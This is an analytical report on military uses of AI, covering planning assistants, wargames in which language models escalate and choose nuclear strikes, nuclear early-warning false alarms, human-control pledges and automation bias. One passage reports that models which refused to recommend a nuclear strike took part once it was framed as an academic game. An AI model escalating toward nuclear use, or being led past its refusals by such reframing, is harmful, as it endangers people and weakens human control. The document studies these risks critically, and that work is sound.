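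The Pentagon announced a second project, the Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and says that people will keep the authority to make targeting decisions. That authority would cover the choice among options, but the agents still select which findings become options. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

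### How a language model makes and scores a plan

In an early experiment at the Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich built a planning assistant, which they described in *COA-GPT* (2024). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo short extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of all units with their positions. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective on the far side.

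The model produced a named plan, a short explanation of its strategy and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A command could direct a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary English. The first version took seconds and the final version a few minutes.

A language model writes a plan piece by piece, choosing from the words that its training makes likely after the text so far. The choice is partly random, so the same request can produce a different plan the next time. The doctrine in the request makes military language and familiar manoeuvres more likely, but the model does not work through moves and replies as a chess program does, and it has no separate step that proves the plan will work.

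A separate program, a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, scored the plans. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge. A tank that stays on the near bank scores nothing. A tank that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed scores 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. By setting these points, the researchers decided that this trade was worth making. They gave no points for sparing civilians or saving ammunition for the next day.

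Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert. The expert had the advantage of giving orders throughout the battle, whereas the model gave each unit a single command at the start. The model also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies.

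The enemy in these battles did not adapt. Its units moved to fixed positions near the crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Military staffs run wargames largely to find out how an enemy might respond, so a good score against this opponent is weak evidence of performance against a real one. The researchers planned to add an enemy with its own intentions and strategies.

In the experiment, the plans' scores rose and varied less after the system received two rounds of human instructions, such as an order to send the friendly aircraft directly against the enemy's. But the researchers used the same instructions every time to make the comparison fair, so they did not test whether a commander would notice a flaw in a plan. The system also ran its simulations only after a person had approved the plan. In a real headquarters, the commander would need those results before deciding.

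### The escalation experiments

A plan for a river crossing has a clear aim and can be scored on whether it achieves it. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, the best plan may be one that prevents a battle. Several groups of researchers have therefore tested whether language models escalate, meaning that they choose increasingly threatening or violent steps.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started it from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack.

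All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Rivera and colleagues reported one model's results separately because it had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

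*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

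All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the President's priorities to its instructions, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The simulated players also agreed with one another too readily, in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This lack of disagreement is a serious weakness in a planning tool, because a staff needs someone in the wargame who will argue that the plan is bad.

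Newer models also escalated in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games had 329 turns in total.

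At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose any. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

In Payne's wargames without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it won 75 per cent of its matches and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A safety test without deadlines would have missed this behaviour, and military plans often include deadlines. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline.

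GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached that level twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more severe one. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The side that suffered the accident was informed of it, but its opponent saw only the action. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once.

### The same question, five times

A planner who asks a model for advice usually sees one answer, but the model may give a different one if asked again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company that builds Thunderforge,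 although the results do little to promote its products.

In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, its five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. That mix occurred in 42 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and 13 per cent for Gemini. Although Gemini was more consistent in this respect, it chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

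Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Counting threats and use together, the models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of responses. The average was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In an earlier benchmark of general foreign policy, described in *Managing Escalation*, models were most aggressive when they played the United States, so a model's behaviour on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

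Wording affected the models' choices less than the country did. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which nine models faced the same history and only the language changed. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all of them took part once the researchers presented the strike as a move in an academic game. A headquarters therefore cannot rely on a model's refusals as a safeguard, since much military planning already takes the form of exercises and games.

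### What the games can prove

A fair objection is that these crises are artificial. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. That rule rewarded escalation and may partly explain why no model ever made a concession. In a real crisis, a leader might gain more from a concession that ends the danger than from a few miles of territory.

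Payne replies to the related objection that his descriptions of the two countries drew on the Cold War and may have primed the models to imitate it. He points out that the models played both sides and behaved very differently from one another under the same descriptions. This is a good answer to the worry about priming, but it does not address the point about incentives, because all the models played under the same rule. Still, GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline shows that the rule did not force a model to escalate.

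Another objection is that a different prompt might have produced a different result. Rivera and colleagues accept that their wording probably affected the models, and they warn against treating the results as a general forecast. But they also expect real users to give models goals and historical background, much as the study did. Sensitivity to the prompt is itself a concern for commanders, because two officers who describe the same crisis in slightly different words could receive different advice without knowing it.

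The models also had nothing at stake. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was simulated, but no model loses its life or its country if it chooses badly. A model in a real headquarters would have nothing at stake either, so this objection gives little reason to think it would behave better there. It is a stronger objection to the comparison with human experts, who may also have taken the game less seriously than they would take a war.

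The lack of a human baseline is a better reason for caution. Lamparth and colleagues had one, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran their scenarios with human players. Payne's and Jensen's results show how models differ from one another and from one run to the next, but they do not show that models are more dangerous than human leaders. Jensen and colleagues add that some differences between countries may be reasonable, because real nuclear doctrines differ.

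None of these studies tested Thunderforge or the Agent Network. A fielded system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more immediate concern is the advice the models give to the people who make those decisions, well before anyone considers a launch.

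### Keeping the signature but losing the plan

A language model can mislead a commander just as a human adviser can, but its advice arrives faster and often in a more finished form. Rivera and colleagues warned that decision-makers may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, "effectively leaving the agent in charge". This would be a form of automation bias. Even a careful commander can lose control if the software has set the assumptions behind the plans she compares.

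Suppose the software offers the brigade commander two ways to cross the river and estimates how many vehicles each would cost her.

| Plan | Vehicles lost if enemy reinforcements arrive | Vehicles lost if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cross tonight | 30 | 30 |
| Wait three days for another bridge | 60 | 10 |

The software assumes that reinforcements are on their way, so it recommends crossing tonight and losing 30 vehicles instead of 60. But if the probability of reinforcements is p, waiting costs an average of:

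60p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 50p

The average loss from waiting is less than 30 vehicles whenever p is below 0.4. If the brigade's intelligence officer puts p at 0.2, waiting would lose an average of 20 vehicles and would be the better plan. The commander would not see this if her screen showed only the losses of 30 and 60. She would sign the order to cross, and the record would show that she had compared two plans, although the assumption had already determined which one looked better.

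Running more simulations would not expose a wrong assumption that they all share. If 10,000 runs put the chance of success at 80 per cent, the margin of error from random variation is less than one percentage point, so the figure looks trustworthy. But if every run assumes that the enemy will stay in its trenches, and the enemy attacks instead, the real chance of success could be 40 per cent.

A missing option is even harder to notice than a hidden assumption. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added as a choice. Models picked it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms control responses, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original list had offered only cooperation or refusal. The researchers could match most of the models' alternatives to an option on the original list, so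 the lists were not badly wrong, but the conditions may be the most important part of a negotiation.

In that experiment, a model chose from options that people had written. Planning software reverses the roles, and a commander can be just as limited by the options a model gives her. If both plans for the river crossing involve an assault, she may not think of surrounding the town or offering its garrison safe passage out.

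A staff could guard against this by writing down its own assumptions before opening the software. It could require each recommendation to include the assumption that would reverse the ranking and the value at which it would do so, such as the 40 per cent in the example. One officer could write a plan without the software's help. The staff could also submit the same request five times, since a plan that comes first in only two of the five runs deserves less trust than its score suggests.

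These checks take up time that the software is meant to save. A staff that finishes its mission analysis 36 per cent faster could use the time saved for the checks, but it will be under pressure to issue the order sooner instead, especially if its commanders believe that the side that decides faster wins. *Managing Escalation* points out that leaders sometimes need to slow a crisis down so that tempers can cool.

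### From a false detection to a feared attack

Mistakes can also pass from one military function to another. Thunderforge's design combines software for sensor data, campaign planning and resource allocation. These links save officers from copying information by hand, but they also remove some of the chances for a person to question it.

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, share a tense border. On Monday, A's detection software labels six covered lorries in an image of a forest on B's side as missile launchers. The lorries are actually carrying drilling equipment. The analyst on duty has several hundred images to review and accepts the label.

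On Tuesday, A's planning software treats the launchers as confirmed and B as preparing to strike, so it leaves out the option of waiting for a better image. The commander picks the mildest of the remaining plans, which moves an air-defence brigade closer to the border. On Wednesday, A's logistics software calculates what the brigade will need and sends fuel, missiles and a field hospital forward on 200 trucks. A supply officer checks the quantities and finds them correct.

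B's satellites photograph the trucks on Thursday. B's officers cannot read A's plan, so they do not know it is defensive. They see fuel, missiles and hospital beds moving towards them, as they would expect to before an attack. They move their real missile launchers out of their bases to protect the launchers. On Friday, A's software correctly detects them, which appears to confirm its false detection from Monday.

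The models in Payne's games faced the same difficulty, since they could not tell an opponent's accident from a deliberate attack. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that "rational defensive actions appear as aggressive preparations to the other side", and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply.

Small error rates add up along such a chain. If detection, planning and supply each work correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is:

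0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

About one chain in seven would therefore contain at least one mistake. The errors in the example are not independent, because the false label affected every later step. The logistics software worked correctly, so making it more accurate would not have changed the outcome. The analyst, the commander and the supply officer each approved one step, but nobody looked at the lorries again after Monday.

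Correcting a mistaken detection may not correct the orders already based on it. Suppose the analyst receives a sharper image on Wednesday evening and deletes the label. The launchers disappear from A's map, but the trucks keep driving because their orders mention only a brigade that needs fuel. If the software had kept a link from the supply order to the detection that prompted it, it could have alerted the commander that night. She could then have stopped the trucks before B detected them by satellite, or asked her government to tell B why they were there.

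## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

A nuclear early-warning system watches for missile launches and alerts a country's leaders if an attack appears to be coming. In the border example, officers had several days to notice that the launchers were lorries. People would have only minutes to find a mistake in a nuclear warning, because a missile from a Russian silo would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine off the coast could arrive in less than 15.

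### From sensor to launch order

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch, and software estimates how many missiles there are and where they are heading. Ground radars pick them up later, once they rise above the horizon. In the American system, officers at NORAD, a joint command with Canada, then judge how far to trust the warning. They check that the sensors are working and ask whether the launch could be a test or a space rocket.

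If the warning still looks real, the officers open a conference call that can bring in the Pentagon, Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and finally the president. A senior commander describes the attack and sets out prepared options, each with its own targets. The president can choose one without anyone else's consent. He proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends a coded order to the launch crews. The crews check that the order is authentic, but they cannot check the warning behind it, and nobody can call back a missile in flight.

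AI could assist at every step before the launch order. It could recognise missile plumes, merge satellite and radar data, search images for mobile launchers leaving their garages, and draft options. General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. Governments publish little about what AI they have installed. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both the United States and China showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

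Automation in this field is older than modern AI. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which dates from the 1980s, works only if leaders switch it on in a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker can launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. The crew is in the loop, but the leaders have already made most of the decision by turning the system on.

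### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile force showed a large Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. NORAD later built a separate site for such tests.

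On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber and missile headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then many more. NORAD's sensors showed nothing. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers dismissed the warning within minutes because the displays disagreed and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. The cause was a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD constantly sent out test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

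Robert Gates, a former CIA director, describes one of these nights in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), although accounts differ on whether it was 1979 or 1980. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report that hundreds of missiles were on their way, then rang again to say there were more than 2,000. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order a response. He was about to telephone the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

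The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Satellites indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Soviet radars showed nothing, but missiles from America would not yet have been within their range, so Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

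Petrov stopped a false warning from going up the chain of command as a real one. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong, because he could not launch anything himself, his superiors might also have doubted the warning, and much of the story rests on his own memory.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Warning officers look for confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo.

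The protection depends on the two kinds of sensor failing independently. Suppose each kind falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If instead one in ten false reports has a cause that affects both kinds, such as a faulty software update, both will report the same false attack about once in 10,000 days, or once in 27 years.

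An AI program that merges the two feeds into a single estimate could become such a shared cause. It could usefully combine faint signals that mean little separately and detect odd readings from one sensor. But a fault in the program would affect everything the officer sees, even if the satellite and the radar were both working perfectly. Something similar happened in 1979 and 1980, when computers produced false warnings although the sensors were working correctly. People found the errors by checking the sensor data directly.

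The program could also use one sensor's alarm to change how it reads the other. Suppose it normally mistakes radar noise for a missile once in 1,000 checks. After a satellite alarm, it accepts weaker radar echoes and makes that mistake once in 20 checks, so a false satellite alarm is now 50 times more likely to be falsely confirmed. The officer sees two kinds of sensor agree and cannot tell that the second result depended on the first.

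A safer design would assess each feed separately before combining them, and show both results beside any combined estimate. If the software put the probability of an attack at 98 per cent while the radar showed nothing, the officer would need to see that at once. She would also need a direct line to the radar station that bypassed the software.

### What governments have promised

Four texts set out who or what may control a nuclear launch, and they differ in how much of the chain they cover.

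| Text | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| United States defence act, December 2024 | The carrying out of the president's decision | Policy stated in law |
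| Senate Armed Services Committee, June 2026 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon | Draft law |

The three countries' pledge, made at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is the broadest because it also covers the warnings and advice that inform a decision. Britain has separately promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The Biden–Xi statement, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), includes China but covers only the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement.

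The 2024 act states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision, but it sets no penalty and provides for no inspections. The Senate committee's text would go further and categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The clause is part of a wider set of rules on military AI in the U.S. Senate's annual defence policy bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

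The bill's prospects are poor to middling. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending. A spending dispute could therefore delay the nuclear clause even if nobody objects to it.

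Some people have argued for what the ban would forbid. In 2019 two American academics, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance, because they feared a president would run out of time. A ban in law would rule out such a system, and a later president could not drop the ban as easily as a policy statement.

### What a ban on launch decisions leaves open

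Suppose a president's screen shows 300 missiles approaching, a 97 per cent probability that the attack is real, three options and a six-minute countdown. AI has merged the sensor data, picked the targets and written the options. The president chooses the second option. The Senate committee's ban would allow this, because a person decided to launch.

Warning software affects whether the president believes an attack is under way, and targeting software affects what he believes a strike would achieve. If he is told that the targeting software has located 95 per cent of an enemy's mobile launchers, he may think he can destroy them before they fire. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the surviving launchers could destroy American cities. An enemy that suspects its launchers are visible also has a reason to use them early, even if the software is much less accurate than the enemy fears.

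Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left this ban out of its text. The ban would address a gap, but it would not apply to the warning system, and its effect would depend on what counts as targeting. An analyst might use AI to find a launcher in a satellite image, and a planner might add that launcher to a nuclear target list a month later. A narrow ban would cover only the planner's list, while a broad one might stop the military from using ordinary image-recognition software on any site that could become a nuclear target.

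Advice is harder still to regulate, since a summary can steer a decision without recommending anything. It might describe retaliation first and waiting last, or leave out that the radar has not confirmed the attack. In simulated crises, one language model was far more likely to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline, which gives some reason for concern. The 2022 pledge covers actions that inform a decision, but it requires only human "control and involvement". An officer who passes on the software's summary without reading it could arguably count as involved.

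### Whether AI could prevent a false alarm

Supporters of AI in warning systems can point to the same three incidents. Software trained on years of satellite images might recognise sunlight on clouds and reject an alarm like the one in 1983. A simple consistency check might have caught the faulty chip in 1980, since the number of real missiles would not rise and fall in multiples of two. AI could also watch bases and submarines in the weeks before an alarm. If it found no sign of preparations for war, officers would have another reason to doubt a sudden warning.

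Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If people take six minutes to assess a warning and software takes two, a president who would have had seven minutes to decide has eleven, which could be enough to wait for radar confirmation.

Software trained to detect a nuclear missile attack would have no real examples to learn from, because no country has ever suffered one. Developers would have to use missile tests and simulations instead. They have more examples of false alarms, but the next one may have a cause that nobody has seen before, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 did. Because real attacks are so rare, almost every alarm would be false even with a very accurate detector.

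A more reliable system could also make its operators less careful. Petrov was sceptical partly because he knew his system had faults. An officer who has seen no false alarm in ten years has less reason to doubt the first one, and less practice checking alarms.

It is also uncertain whether leaders would get the extra minutes, because a military that assesses a warning four minutes sooner could launch four minutes sooner. Governments can gain much more time without AI by deciding not to retaliate until warheads have exploded. Submarines at sea would probably survive to fire back. Critics reply that this policy would sacrifice the missiles in silos and perhaps the leaders themselves, which is why the United States keeps the option of launching earlier.

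The best use of AI in nuclear warning is probably to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. Software could be allowed to flag a likely fault or a missing confirmation, while only people working from separate sensor feeds could raise the alert level. An enemy might try to exploit this by making a real attack look like a malfunction. But if the software wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, the submarines could still retaliate, whereas launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

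### The US–China dialogue

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November. They also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early December, no public account appeared to show that the dialogue had covered nuclear warning or launch.

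The announced agenda of the US-China dialogue on AI does not focus on nuclear warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An earlier round took place within trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade and finance officials can arrange an alert channel, but they do not run the nuclear warning centres.

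After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

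On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the points of agreement.

Proposals from outside government are more specific. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, the American researcher Melanie Sisson proposes that the United States and China let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. In the same publication, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a ban on AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks those systems. Neither government has endorsed these proposals. Former American officials also held unofficial talks in Beijing on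 preventing accidental or mistaken nuclear use, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states might cooperate more readily on AI in the nuclear field than on the weapons themselves. However, a promise about software is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not how a warning centre reached its conclusion.

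Jiang also asks the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Bessent's word "involved" is at least as vague as "meaningful human control".

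## How well people supervise automated systems

Governments that promise to keep a human involved assume that the human will notice when the machine is wrong. A supervisor has to reject bad output and accept good output, and people can fail at either task. Automation bias leads them to accept bad output, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject a program's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment.

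### Why people miss a machine's errors

A person with automation bias may act on wrong output, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. Psychologists call this an error of commission. She may also make an error of omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, even though she could have seen the danger herself.

Experiments support the worry, familiar from nuclear warning, that a reliable machine makes its supervisor less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors through such carelessness when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that people are bad at looking for things they seldom find. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described in *Nature*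 in 2005, civilians missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Military software may soon be reliable enough that the people supervising it check it less carefully. A US Air Force colonel said that 97 per cent of the recommendations from the best planning software in a recent experiment were viable (Breaking Defense, 2026). At that rate, about three in every 100 plans would be bad, and an officer who had just reviewed 30 good ones in a row might no longer be looking closely.

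A supervisor might have too many plans to review. Henley (2025) reports that in one experiment, software generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone. A staff that used to compare three plans in an hour would then have 90 to compare in the same time, or 40 seconds for each. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a similar illustration for targeting, in which people identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 in a day.

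Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope among AI's supporters that people who hand over technical details will have more time for important choices. But an analyst who no longer examines images may lose the ability to tell when the software has misread one. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

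Commanders can weaken supervision even when the reviewer is alert and skilled. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, argues that deliberation shrinks when armed forces measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures might call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. Training officers to correct psychological bias would not help in that case, because the excess trust comes from the procedure.

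The same paper gives the Vincennes as an example of the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, but that crew acted on one another's mistaken reports, which is different from distrusting the computer. Experiments provide clearer evidence of algorithm aversion.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Its reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors but also overrides 5 per cent of the correct decisions.

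The system makes 200 errors, of which she catches 120 and misses 80. It also produces 9,800 correct outputs, and she overrides 490 of them. The total after her review is:

80 + 490 = 570 errors, or 5.7 per cent

The reviewer's checks have nearly tripled the number of errors, even though she catches most of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overrides only about 5 per cent of its correct outputs. The machine is right so often that these wrong overrides outnumber the mistakes she catches.

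The review may still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. She removes 120 errors and adds 490, so the review reduces total harm only if the average error she removes is more than 490 ÷ 120, or about 4.1, times as harmful as the average error she adds. In targeting, she might prevent an attack on a clinic but delay attacks on four missile launchers. Most people would accept that if the launchers were not about to fire. In air defence, each mistaken override might let a missile through, so the same reviewer could do more harm than good.

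The value of review also depends on how often the machine is wrong. At these catch and override rates, review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong in more than 7.7 per cent of cases. If an armed force keeps the same review procedure while its software improves, review may therefore begin to add more errors than it removes. The force would not notice this if it recorded only the errors that reviewers caught.

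### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on how people use AI advice in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy.

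After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received a suggestion and could then change the answer. The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the suggestion was right. This produced eight conditions, and a ninth had no suggestion.

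People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an algorithm, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

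The curve counts all switches, including those where people took good advice and corrected a mistake, so it does not directly measure automation bias. Its top end is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI knowledge correctly. There is some evidence that AI background improved people's choices as well as changing how often they switched. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

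Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many also had good reason to follow an adviser that had apparently been trained for the task. A professional who can identify aircraft has less reason to defer, and participants with perfect practice scores did switch less often on AI advice (18 per cent) than those who got every practice round wrong (over 25 per cent).

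### Experiments with military personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains American army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture.

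The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The rounds counted include those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The cadets also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow bad advice, so the difference could come from the cadets' selection, training or motivation.

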